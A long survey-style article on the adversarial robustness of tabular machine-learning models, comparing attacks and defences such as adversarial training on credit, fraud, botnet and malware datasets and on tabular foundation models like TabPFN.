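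TabTransformer's large gain on the loans also comes with more false alarms, though the increase is smaller. After adversarial training, it flags about 45% of reliable borrowers, up from 38%. Its gain on the phishing data is more modest, but the share of legitimate addresses it flags rises only from 6% to 8%.

### Models pretrained on many tables

Each network so far learns from one table. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL instead learn once from many synthetic tables. To use one, a lender supplies a new application and a set of past loans with their outcomes, called the context. The model then predicts the new application's outcome without further training. Since the model uses the same weights for every dataset, its robustness might carry over from one dataset to another.

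Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this with CAPGD and CAA on three of the five datasets. They gave the attacker full access to the model and its context but left the context unchanged. The models accept at most 500 features, which ruled out the botnet and malware datasets, the two on which specialised networks had looked most robust.

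| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | CAPGD | CAA | CAA, hardened context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | TabPFN v2 | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% | 41.2% |
| Loans | TabICL | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% | 39.6% |
| Phishing | TabPFN v2 | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% | 69.4% |
| Phishing | TabICL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% | 75.6% |
| Intensive care | TabPFN v2 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% | 51.5% |
| Intensive care | TabICL | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% | 54.7% |

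With the same weights, robust accuracy ranged from 9% to 31% depending on the dataset, so reusing the weights did not preserve robustness. The datasets fell in the same order as for TabTransformer and XGBoost, with loans the easiest to attack and intensive care the hardest. The order is different for random forests and TabNet, so it does not depend on the data alone.

In the study by Djilani and colleagues, the foundation models TabPFN and TabICL were about as fragile as a typical model for these tables. Among all nine models, they ranked fourth and fifth on loans and phishing, and sixth and seventh on intensive care. The researchers conclude that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones, which is true of the comparison with STG, the most robust specialised network on all three datasets.

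The phishing results call for the same caution as the botnet results. Under CAPGD, TabICL looks much more robust than TabPFN, but under CAA it is slightly less robust. Doubling or quadrupling the search would have lowered both figures further. Between 50 and 200 generations of MOEVA, robust accuracy fell by more than half on the phishing data but hardly changed on the loans, so a number of generations that is enough for the loans is evidently too few for phishing.

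The last column of the table shows a defence specific to these models. Djilani and colleagues replaced records in the context with adversarial versions that kept their correct labels, and left the weights unchanged. This helped on every dataset and barely affected clean accuracy. Adversarial training of the weights helped much less, raising TabPFN's accuracy under attack on the loans only from 9.0% to 12.0%. The hardened foundation models are more consistent than specialised networks after adversarial training, but seldom the best. STG, one of the specialised networks, reached 89.8% on phishing but only 13.4% on the loans.

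How well the defence works depends on the attack used to produce the altered context. When the researchers used CAPGD to harden TabPFN on the phishing data, robust accuracy was 94.7% against CAPGD but 25.9% against CAA, which is almost the same as CAA leaves without any defence.

### Transferred attacks on TabPFN

An attacker can sometimes fool a foundation model without access to it. On the loan data, Djilani and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on VIME, a specialised model, lowered TabPFN to 9.9% and TabICL to 8.8%, about as low as direct attacks did. On the phishing data, examples made on RLN, another specialised model, lowered TabICL to 17.5%, slightly below the direct attack's result, but left TabPFN at 63.0%. On the intensive care data, no specialised model's examples brought either foundation model below 50%.

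An attacker could also run a copy of the foundation model, which anyone can set up without training, and would then have to guess only the context. How much a good guess helps again depends on the dataset. On the loans, an attacker with the exact context lowered TabPFN to 9.2%, one with a different sample of loans from the same source lowered it to 32.6%, and one with a tenth of the true context lowered it to 46.0%. On intensive care, the three figures were 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9%. Keeping the context secret might therefore help a lender a good deal but would help a hospital little.

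In a bachelor thesis at Leiden University, *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, Scholten (2026) tested whether TabPFN is more robust than simpler models. The data were purely numeric, with no rules between features, and the attacks were FGSM and PGD with a range of ℓ∞ budgets. On five artificial datasets, TabPFN withstood FGSM better than logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM) at budgets above half a standard deviation per feature. Most of this advantage disappeared under PGD, which takes several steps, probably because a single gradient points in a poor direction for attacking TabPFN.

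On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, a standard table of tumour measurements, TabPFN kept a clear advantage even under PGD. Scholten then tested TabPFN on the adversarial examples that logistic regression and the SVM had misclassified, and it misclassified nearly all of them too. TabPFN was therefore vulnerable to changes within the budget that the direct attacks had failed to find.

PGD on TabPFN took about 16.5 times as long as FGSM, and the thesis used only five steps from each of five starting points. With more steps, PGD might have found some of the missing examples without any transfer. On one artificial dataset, PGD's success rate fell at some points as the budget grew, which is another sign that it was missing successful changes.

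Scholten repeated the transfer test on four more datasets, and the breast cancer result did not hold on all of them. Spambase, a table of word frequencies in emails, gave nearly the same result, and a table of sonar readings gave a similar one mainly at larger budgets. On Ionosphere, a table of radar signals, examples transferred about equally well in both directions and the results were mixed. An evaluator can therefore use transferred examples to expose a weak direct attack, but if those examples fail on a new dataset, that would not show that the direct attack was strong enough.

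Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, used transfer attacks from the start. They attacked TabICL, XGBoost and a newer version of TabPFN on two network traffic datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. For each target, they trained a small neural network to imitate its output probabilities, ran 50 steps of PGD on the imitation, and tested the altered records on the target. They counted only records that the target had classified correctly before the attack, and compared the attack with random noise of the same maximum size. The attack was more effective than the noise in most settings, for budgets from 0.05 to 0.5 standard deviations, so the targets were not simply sensitive to any disturbance.

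The way the researchers prepared the data probably affects these results. They removed every feature that could classify more than 97% of the records on its own, including seven from CIC-IDS2017 and one from N-BaIoT. A model that kept such a feature might rely on it almost entirely, and its robustness would then depend on whether an attacker can change that one value. The researchers also removed duplicates, which made up about 41% of N-BaIoT.

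The attack could change every remaining feature and was not constrained by the rules of network traffic, so Nassiri and colleagues treat its successes as a weakness of the models, not as proof that someone could send such traffic. They also kept invalid records, which Simonetto and colleagues discarded, so their evasion rates cannot be compared with robust accuracy in TabularBench, even for the same model.

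## Fraud detection: one model, three ways of testing

*FraudBench*, which researchers in Sydney published in August 2026, tests how much the treatment of invalid records affects a result. It keeps the dataset, the trained model and the perturbation budget the same, and changes only how the test handles the rules that valid records must follow. Separate studies, such as the two that disagreed about network traffic, differ in too many other ways to show this effect.

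The benchmark covers Lending Club's consumer loans, online payments from the IEEE-CIS fraud detection competition, a widely used set of European card payments, and simulated card payments from Sparkov. The main target is a small neural network, and the main attack is CAPGD with ten steps. The budget is an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 after scaling, or a tenth of a standard deviation for a numeric feature. In the Lending Club sample used by *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, that is about $840 of loan amount or $6,200 of income.

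### The instalment formula

The loans have the strictest rule in the benchmark. The monthly instalment must equal

P · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

where P is the loan amount, r the monthly interest rate and t the term in months. The invented loan application asks for $12,000 over 36 months at 10% a year, so r is about 0.00833 and (1 + r)^36 is about 1.348. The instalment is 12,000 × 0.00833 × 1.348 / 0.348, or $387.

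Suppose one step of an attack lowers the loan amount to $11,500 and raises the instalment to $400, because the model treats the two columns as unrelated. The formula requires $371, so no such loan can exist. An unconstrained test keeps the record and counts any changed prediction as a success. Post-hoc filtering lets the attack finish and then discards the record. A constraint-integrated attack changes the instalment to $371 and continues from the corrected record.

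The researchers ran the integrated attack both with and without a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which features an attacker can change. One step is

x(t+1) = R[ Π( x(t) + m · Δ ) ]

where Δ is the change that the attack proposes, m is the mask, Π brings the record back within the budget, and R repairs it. The mask multiplies any change to a credit bureau field by zero. Borrowers can still alter what they report themselves, such as their income and the purpose of the loan.

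For categorical features, the repair sets the largest column in a one-hot group to 1 and the others to 0. With a budget of 0.1, this always restores the original category, because no other column can become the largest. The integrated attacks on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov therefore change only numerical features, although a real fraudster may well be able to use a different type of card.

### Accuracy and PR-AUC when fraud is rare

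Only 492 of the 284,807 European card payments are fraudulent, so a model that approves every payment is 99.83% accurate. Accuracy can also hide a successful attack. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attacked a logistic regression trained on these payments. The share of frauds the model caught fell from 92% to 56%, but its accuracy stayed at 99% because the attack added only about 35 errors in a test set of nearly 57,000 payments.

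*FraudBench* instead uses PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds that the model flags. Flagging more payments raises recall but usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall.

Suppose two of ten payments are fraudulent, and a model ranks them first and fourth by risk. Precision is 1/1 at the first fraud and 2/4 at the second. Their average, a common approximation of the area under the precision-recall curve, is 0.75. If an attack pushes the frauds down to third and tenth place, the average falls to (1/3 + 2/10) / 2, or 0.27.

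The same PR-AUC can be good on one dataset and poor on another. In *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) point out that random guessing scores π, the share of positive cases, and prove that even the worst possible ranking scores

1 + (1 − π) · ln(1 − π) / π

The table applies this to the neural network's results under the unconstrained attack.

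| Dataset | Worst possible | Random guessing | No attack | Unconstrained attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.107 | 0.200 | 0.308 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.433 | 0.075 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.626 | 0.005 |
| European card payments | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.683 | 0.598 |

The network's score fell by a larger percentage on IEEE-CIS (83%) than on the loans (66%). But the loan score is at its minimum, which means the network ranks practically every reliable borrower as riskier than every defaulter. (The score is slightly below 0.107, perhaps because the default rate among the tested loans is a little under 20%.) On IEEE-CIS, the attacked network still does twice as well as random guessing.

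Researchers disagree about when to use PR-AUC. The usual alternative is ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fraud ranks above a randomly chosen legitimate payment. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) warns that ROC plots can be deceptive when one class is rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that rarity alone is no reason to prefer PR-AUC. ROC AUC improves by the same amount whichever ranking mistake a model corrects, while PR-AUC improves more when the mistake is near the top of the ranking. PR-AUC therefore suits a bank that can investigate only its most suspicious payments, but is less suitable for a lender mainly concerned about defaulters that the model ranks as safe.

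### Filtering against integration

The table gives the number of valid changed predictions, averaged over three runs, with PR-AUC in brackets. A changed prediction is valid if the altered record obeys all the rules the researchers wrote for the dataset. The test sets differ in size, so the counts are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | No constraints | Filtering | Integration | Integration and mask |
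|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 (0.105) | 3.7 (0.306) | 2,071.0 (0.105) | 2,832.3 (0.105) |
| IEEE-CIS | 0 (0.075) | 0 (0.433) | 93.7 (0.079) | 4.3 (0.412) |
| Sparkov | 0 (0.005) | 0 (0.626) | 17.0 (0.440) | 13.0 (0.501) |

On the loan data, the integrated attack succeeds more than 2,000 times, while filtering the results of an unconstrained attack on the same network, with the same budget, leaves fewer than four successes. An unconstrained attack almost never produces the right instalment by chance, so filtering removes nearly everything it finds, however many valid applications would fool the network. Someone who looked only at the filtered results would wrongly conclude that borrowers can hardly ever fool this network.

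The PR-AUC after filtering is no better as a measure of robustness. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, almost no attacked records pass the filter, and the scores of 0.433 and 0.626 are the same as the network's scores without an attack. The researchers describe filtering as removing invalid records, but given these scores, the benchmark appears to replace them with the original records. The researchers also caution against reading the filtered score as robustness.

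On Sparkov, by contrast, the unconstrained test overstates the model's vulnerability. PR-AUC falls from 0.626 to 0.005, but every changed prediction comes from an impossible record. When the attack has to produce valid payments, PR-AUC falls only to 0.440.

Discounting invalid results, like filtering them, can make a model look more robust than it is. The network intrusion model in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* averaged 83 out of 100 under attacks that ignored the rules and 65 under attacks suited to tabular data.

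### Why the mask had opposite effects

A change can be valid but out of the attacker's reach. For example, raising a credit bureau score from 660 to 700 breaks no rule, but the field is immutable. An attacker can also make invalid changes, such as submitting an application with the wrong instalment. Without a mask, the integrated attack may change fields that the attacker cannot control. It may also break some rules, because its repair does not cover all of them.

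Adding the mask raised the number of valid changed predictions on the loans and almost eliminated them on IEEE-CIS. On the loans, 2,071 changed predictions were valid without the mask. These were 73.2% of all changed predictions, so the total was about 2,829. With the mask, the total was 2,832, and all of them were valid. Freezing the immutable fields therefore did not weaken the attack there. It probably stopped the attack from breaking rules that the repair does not cover, such as the rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts.

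Without the mask, 47.4% of the changed predictions on IEEE-CIS were valid, about 198 in total. With the mask, only 4.3 valid changes remained, and PR-AUC rose from 0.079 to 0.412, close to its value without an attack. The network evidently relies mostly on features that the mask freezes.

A linear score makes the reason easy to see. With a budget of ε, an attacker can move the score by at most

ε × the sum of |weight| over the features the attacker can change

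The invented loan classifier has weights of 2 for income, −3 for loan amount and −1 for open accounts. With a budget of 0.06 per feature, an applicant who can change all three features can move the score by 0.36. Freezing the number of open accounts reduces this only to 0.30, but freezing income and loan amount instead reduces it to 0.06. If a lender's model gave most of its weight to open accounts, freezing that feature would reduce the movement more than freezing the other two. The danger depends on how much the model relies on the features an attacker can change, so the number of immutable features is a poor guide to robustness on a new dataset.

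This overlap may differ even between similar lenders. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* let attackers change the same financial fields, including income and debt-to-income ratio, in data from Lending Club and Prosper. PGD lowered a neural network's ROC AUC from 0.901 to 0.872 on Lending Club and from 0.698 to 0.587 on Prosper. However, the attack budget was a tenth of each column's range, so the dollar changes it allowed may have differed between the two lenders.

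The 4.3 on IEEE-CIS is weak evidence that payment models are safe in practice. The researchers call the mask conservative, and a fraudster may be able to influence some of the fields it freezes. The researchers also did not run a genetic search like the one that succeeded against the botnet networks after CAPGD had failed. Their attack could not change categorical values, but Kireev and colleagues fooled payment models by changing fields such as the email domain.

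### Attacks on honest customers

The counts of changed predictions mix two kinds of error, which *FraudBench* does not report separately. CAPGD alters each record to raise the model's loss, whether that means making a defaulter look safe or a reliable borrower look risky. A reliable borrower would have no reason to make the second kind of change.

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* uses three gradient-based attacks, including PGD, that only push defaulters towards approval. Under PGD, the share of Lending Club defaulters that the neural network caught fell from 77% to 70%, while the share of reliable borrowers it approved stayed at 82.5%. For a lender, that drop means additional bad loans.

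The distinction also matters for *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025), which tried to express the damage in money. It attacked a neural network that predicts credit default, using PGD with half the budget of the Sydney benchmark. ROC AUC fell from 0.735 to 0.658, and the portfolio's expected loss rose by about 5%. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the amount at risk and by the share of that amount the lender would lose.

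If the probabilities come from the attacked model, as the formula suggests, the 5% is a rise in predicted rather than actual losses. A defaulter who fooled the model would lower the predicted loss and raise the real one, so the increase probably comes from reliable borrowers the attack made look risky. The study is also thin evidence because it describes its data only as a representative credit default dataset and limits each feature separately, so an altered loan could have an instalment that is impossible given its other features.

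### Which model is the most robust?

The Sydney researchers also tested XGBoost and an ensemble that averages the predictions of XGBoost, the neural network and a logistic regression. XGBoost has no gradients for CAPGD to follow, so for this comparison they used Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. On IEEE-CIS, the ranking of the three models depends on the test.

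| Model on IEEE-CIS | PR-AUC, no constraints | PR-AUC, filtering | Attacked records that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 | 21.8% |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 | 12.5% |
| XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 | 3.2% |

The neural network ranks first without constraints but last after filtering. On the loan data, XGBoost ranks first without constraints, but the ensemble overtakes it after filtering. On Sparkov, XGBoost ranks first in both tests.

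Neither ranking is a good guide for a bank. The unconstrained one is based mostly on records that could not exist. The filtered one probably just shows which model is best when nobody attacks it, because the neural network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its clean scores on all three datasets that have rules. The researchers did not run Square Attack with the constraints integrated, so it is unknown how well XGBoost withstands valid attacks on these datasets, even though banks commonly use models of this kind.

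### Defences on each dataset

For the three datasets with rules, the researchers tested defences against the integrated attack with the mask. The card payments dataset has no rules, so they used the unconstrained attack there. Clipping replaces any numeric value more than three standard deviations from the average with the value at that limit.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
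|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| European card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

A bank that used the card payment data to choose its defence would pick the ensemble. But on IEEE-CIS, the ensemble scores slightly below random guessing, and the plain neural network does far better. This may be because the ensemble's other members rely more on fields the attacker can change, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

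Clipping did not help on any dataset. An attack that moves a value by a tenth of a standard deviation seldom pushes it past the clipping limit, so clipping mostly removes information about genuine outliers, some of which may be frauds.

Adversarial training did best on all three datasets with rules, and its gain was by far the largest on the loans. But its score there under attack, 0.316, is higher than the undefended network's score without any attack, 0.308. An attacker can always submit an application unchanged, so no model can score higher against the strongest possible attack than on unaltered data. Adversarial training may also have improved the network's score on unaltered data, which the researchers do not report for this comparison.

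Another explanation is that the network learned to spot the attack. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, a network trained on PGD examples had a ROC AUC of 0.895 on unaltered Lending Club loans and 0.959 on attacked ones. The researchers attribute the higher score on attacked loans to the fixed size of PGD's changes, which the network learns to recognise as a sign of a defaulter. A borrower who made changes of a different size might escape notice. Baviskar found that adversarial training helped much less, raising ROC AUC under attack from 0.658 to 0.666.

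### Ten frauds and two attacks

The ensemble's success on the card payments may be little more than chance. The researchers used a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that, which leaves about ten frauds in the card-payment test set. If one of them drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom, PR-AUC falls by about 0.1. The neural network's clean score averaged 0.683 over the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.189, so differences of the size shown in the table could easily disappear with more runs.

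XGBoost's result on these payments depends on the attack. Its PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack, the highest of the three models, but 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which is no better than random guessing. Its PR-AUC was similar under the two attacks on IEEE-CIS (0.037 and 0.060) and on the loans (0.179 and 0.185), although HopSkipJump ran only twice on IEEE-CIS and once on the loans. HopSkipJump starts from a record that the model already assigns to the wrong class and moves it towards the original, so it may change the card payments more than Square Attack was allowed to.

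Fok and colleagues provide some independent evidence that tree models for these payments are vulnerable. Of 36 altered frauds that had fooled their logistic regression, 34 also fooled a random forest. However, they allowed very large changes to the data. In the example they print, one of the anonymised values changed from −2.0 to 0.2.

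## Text, botnets and malware: does training on simple attacks protect?

Adversarial training is the most common defence for tabular models, used in 18 of the studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared four defences and found that only adversarial training did at least as well on malware as on images.

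Valid adversarial examples can be slow to produce. AIMED, an attack that alters malicious Windows programs and runs each one to check that it still works, takes about 45 seconds per program. PGD takes two thousandths of a second to alter the numbers that describe a program, but there may be no working program that matches the new numbers. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on these faster examples protects a model against valid attacks.

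They call an attack realistic if its results could exist outside the computer model, and unrealistic if they could not or if there is no guarantee that they could. They compared the two kinds on seven datasets.

| | Text | Botnet traffic | Windows malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | film reviews, offensive tweets, news | three botnets: Neris, Rbot, Virut | 17,584 programs, half of them malicious |
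| Model | DistilBERT, a small language model | neural network | random forest |
| Realistic attacks | TextFooler, PWWS | FENCE | AIMED |
| Unrealistic attacks | DeepWordBug | PGD | PGD, MoEvA2 |
| Adversarial examples enter | in the last four of five passes through the data | throughout training | once, as 1,500 extra records |

### Synonyms and misspellings

TextFooler replaces influential words with synonyms, so "poorly executed comedy" might become "faintly executed comedy". DeepWordBug changes letters instead, so the same phrase might become "pKorly executed comedy". A proofreading program eliminated 87% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7% of TextFooler's. The table gives robust accuracy after each kind of training.

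| Dataset | Test attack | Ordinary training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| News | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

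Training on misspellings (DeepWordBug) helped in every row, but always less than training on synonyms (TextFooler). Training on DeepWordBug for 20 passes instead of five did not close the gap. Training on TextFooler protected about as well against PWWS, which also uses synonyms but picks the words differently, as against TextFooler itself.

### Botnets

FENCE changes the feature with the largest gradient and then adjusts the features that a rule connects to it. All of its examples obeyed the known rules of botnet data, while none of PGD's did. Even so, training on either attack raised robust accuracy against FENCE to 100% on all three botnet datasets, from 0% on Neris, 85% on Rbot and 71% on Virut. Training on PGD also reduced performance on unaltered traffic less than training on FENCE did. On Virut, ROC AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.788 with PGD and to 0.719 with FENCE.

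The perfect scores probably would not hold for botnets in general. The researchers attacked only malicious traffic, so a network that flagged everything would also score 100%, and ROC AUC would not reveal this. FENCE also relies on gradients, and in TabularBench a gradient attack found none of the weaknesses that a genetic search found in the botnet networks.

### Malware

MoEvA2 is the genetic search called MOEVA in that benchmark. The researchers ran it with and without rules such as limiting the number of listed imports to the stated total. A record that satisfies these rules may still not correspond to a working program.

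| Examples added to the training data | Share that obey the rules | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| PGD | 0% | 90.6% | 76.8% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 2% | 90.7% | 75.4% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 100% | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.2% | 95.2% |

Only training on AIMED's own examples helped. Examples from MoEvA2 with rules take 36 seconds each to generate, nearly as long as AIMED's, but gave no protection, so obeying the rules between features does not make an example useful for training. Quadrupling the number of unrealistic examples to 6,000 made no difference.

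The malware experiment may have put PGD at a disadvantage. A random forest has no gradients, so the researchers generated the PGD examples on a neural network and added them to the forest's training data once. In the botnet experiment, the model was a neural network, and PGD attacked it directly throughout training. The different results for botnets and malware could therefore be partly due to the training methods.

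### Direction and distance

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing the direction and distance that the attacks move each example. Cosine similarity is 1 if two attacks move it in the same direction and 0 if the directions are at right angles. For example, raising scaled income by 0.06 and lowering the loan amount by 0.06 has a similarity of 1 with doubling both changes, and 0.71 with raising income alone. "Aggressiveness" is the distance moved, divided by the distance to the nearest real example that the model correctly places in the target class. The researchers measured both in the model's last hidden layer for text, and in the input features for the other data.

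| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack | Protection from unrealistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | partial |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | partial |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | full |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | full |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | full |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | none |

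They conclude that training on unrealistic examples protects a model if those examples change the same features as realistic ones, in the same direction and by about the same amount. On Neris, for instance, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses.

Direction distinguishes malware from the other data, but neither direction nor distance distinguishes partial protection from full protection. Film reviews and Neris have almost the same cosine similarity, and FENCE moved Neris records four times as far as PGD did. For text, the researchers also point out that TextFooler's examples are more widely scattered in the hidden layer, so training on DeepWordBug leaves some regions uncovered.

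The malware distance is also doubtful. The published standard deviations are 629 for MoEvA2, whose mean is 0.02, and 0 for AIMED. A sample of this size with such a small mean cannot have a standard deviation of 629, so that figure probably belongs to AIMED. In that case, a few extreme programs account for much of AIMED's mean of 42.

### A different budget for each feature

PGD normally sets the same limit on how much each feature can change, although attackers can change some features much more than others. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) keeps PGD for training but changes the shape of the region it searches.

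Suppose the closest defaulters and reliable borrowers are 1.0 standard deviations apart in income and 1.6 apart in loan amount. If training covers a radius of 0.5 around each applicant, the regions of opposite classes just meet along the income axis, but training leaves a gap of 0.6 uncovered along the loan axis. A radius of 0.8 closes that gap but makes the regions overlap along the income axis, so the same application can have two conflicting labels in training. Radii of 0.5 for income and 0.8 for loan amount avoid both problems.

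To allow such shapes, the researchers replace the usual limit on δ with

‖Ωδ‖₂ ≤ ε

where Ω is a matrix that stretches or shrinks each change before measuring it. In the example, Ω multiplies changes in income by 2 and changes in loan amount by 1.25, and ε is 1. Changing the loan amount alone by 0.7 then counts as 0.875, which is within the budget. Changing income alone by 0.7 counts as 1.4, which is not.

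One way to choose Ω is by importance, giving a larger radius to features that correlate strongly with the label or contribute more to the model's output. This prepares the model for changes that would be effective, but it can waste effort on an important feature that no attacker controls, such as a credit bureau score.

The other way uses correlations between features. The limit is then the Mahalanobis distance, which *TabAttackBench* uses to detect outliers. In German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan records, the loan amount and the repayment period have a correlation of 0.62, because larger loans tend to run longer. With both features in standard deviations, compare two changes that have the same ℓ2 distance of 0.71:

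- raising both by 0.5 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 × √(2 / (1 + 0.62)) = 0.56
- raising the amount by 0.5 and shortening the period by 0.5 has a distance of 0.5 × √(2 / (1 − 0.62)) = 1.15

A budget of 0.8 permits only the first change, which keeps to the usual pattern. However, unusual combinations just use up more of the budget, which does not enforce an exact rule such as the instalment formula.

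The researchers tested the trained networks on examples from other attacks, including altered program files. The table shows the share of altered malicious or high-risk examples each network still detected, at the best training budget for each method. The last column uses correlations among records of the class the attacker wants to imitate.

| Data | No adversarial training | Same radius for all features | Mahalanobis distance |
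|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.9% |
| PDF malware | 11.1% | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| German Credit | 60.0% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Twitter spam | 17.5% | 89.6% | 92.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from adversarial training itself, and the shape of the region adds between 0.4 and 5.5 points. The advantage can be larger when both methods use the same small budget. On Twitter spam, the non-uniform region scored 67.9% and the uniform radius 58.3% at a budget of 0.3, but the uniform radius was slightly better at 0.7.

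The credit result is weak evidence. The 0.4-point difference amounts to less than one of the 155 altered applications. Clean accuracy also fell from 69.7% to about 65%. Approving everyone would be more accurate, since 70% of the applicants in the dataset are good risks. The model may catch some of the extra defaulters under attack only because it rejects more applicants overall.

On Windows malware, knowing what attackers can change helped more than knowing correlations. The test attacks add bytes to a program, which affects only three groups of features. When the researchers let PGD change only those groups during training, the network caught 95.8% of the altered programs, compared with 88.4% for a uniform radius at the same budget. These figures are averages, and against one kind of padded file, the network trained with a uniform radius at its best budget missed 52 programs in 1,000, compared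 with 35 for the network without adversarial training.

### Newer malware attacks

These two studies disagree about whether PGD training protects malware detectors. In the study by Erdemir and colleagues, it raised the share of altered Windows programs caught from 73% to 90%, while in the other it hardly changed that share. Erdemir and colleagues used an easier test, because their programs were altered in advance. An attacker who adapts to the trained network might evade detection more often.

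Newer evidence supports the less favourable result. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) trained a neural network on PGD examples generated throughout training, so the main objection to the random forest experiment does not apply. They tested it with PGD and MalGuise, an attack that reroutes the steps of a Windows program without changing what it does. Without a defence, PGD always succeeded and MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time. Training on PGD cut PGD's success rate to as little as 3.2% but gave no protection against MalGuise. Training on MalGuise cut that attack's success rate to 5.1% but left the detector fully vulnerable to PGD.

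One malware detector learns from older malware with many labels and newer malware with few. It needed adversarial training on both to resist PGD attacks on the newer malware. With adversarial training on the newer malware alone, 28.6% of those attacks succeeded. Against the MalGuise attack, training on altered newer malware was enough, and adding altered older malware reduced detection of ordinary malware by 32–44%. Whether defenders should include old malware in adversarial training therefore depends on the attack they expect.

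Training on realistic examples does not fully protect a detector either. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and Bošanský (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, repeatedly retrained a model from a commercial antivirus product on changes that real programs can undergo. Attack success fell to 0%, but only for a fixed set of changes. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, compared training on their new attack, also called REPLICANT, with training on an older one. Both attacks insert code from harmless Android apps into malware, so both produce valid programs. Training on REPLICANT kept the success rate of both attacks below 17%, while training on the older attack left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT. The protection also shrank when the attacker could insert code that the defender had not used in training.

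On tables too, Djilani and colleagues found that fine-tuning a foundation model on CAPGD's examples did not always make it more robust.

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024), Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues dispute part of the 2022 study, and their November 2025 revision criticises it for relying on simple retraining and weak tests. Their experiments on Android malware confirm that realistic examples help to preserve clean accuracy, but how much robustness these examples add depends on the model and the features. They also found that more adversarial examples can help, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues had advised that if a few unrealistic examples do not improve a model, more never will. That advice fits the 2022 data but may not hold for other detectors.

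*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues for changing how programs are turned into features rather than how detectors are trained. It points out that an attacker can alter almost any feature of a program file by adding useless content.

### From a neural network to tree ensembles

Choosing different features can also make tree ensembles more robust. Because PGD cannot train these ensembles directly, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues used a neural network to prepare the data and trained ordinary trees on the result (*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, 2023).

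The researchers divide numeric features into ten ranges and treat each range as a category. The network's first layer gives every category its own embedding. Training alternates between adjusting these embeddings against an attacker with a budget in dollars and training the rest of the network on unaltered data. If a fraudster can cheaply switch between two email providers, giving both similar embeddings helps the network.

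A tree can treat two providers differently even when their embeddings are similar. If their values are 0.30 and 0.31, for example, the tree can split at 0.305. The researchers therefore replace embeddings that lie close together with their average. Both providers then have the value 0.305, so switching between them cannot change the tree's output. A provider that costs $50 to use can keep its own value, and the tree can still learn from it.

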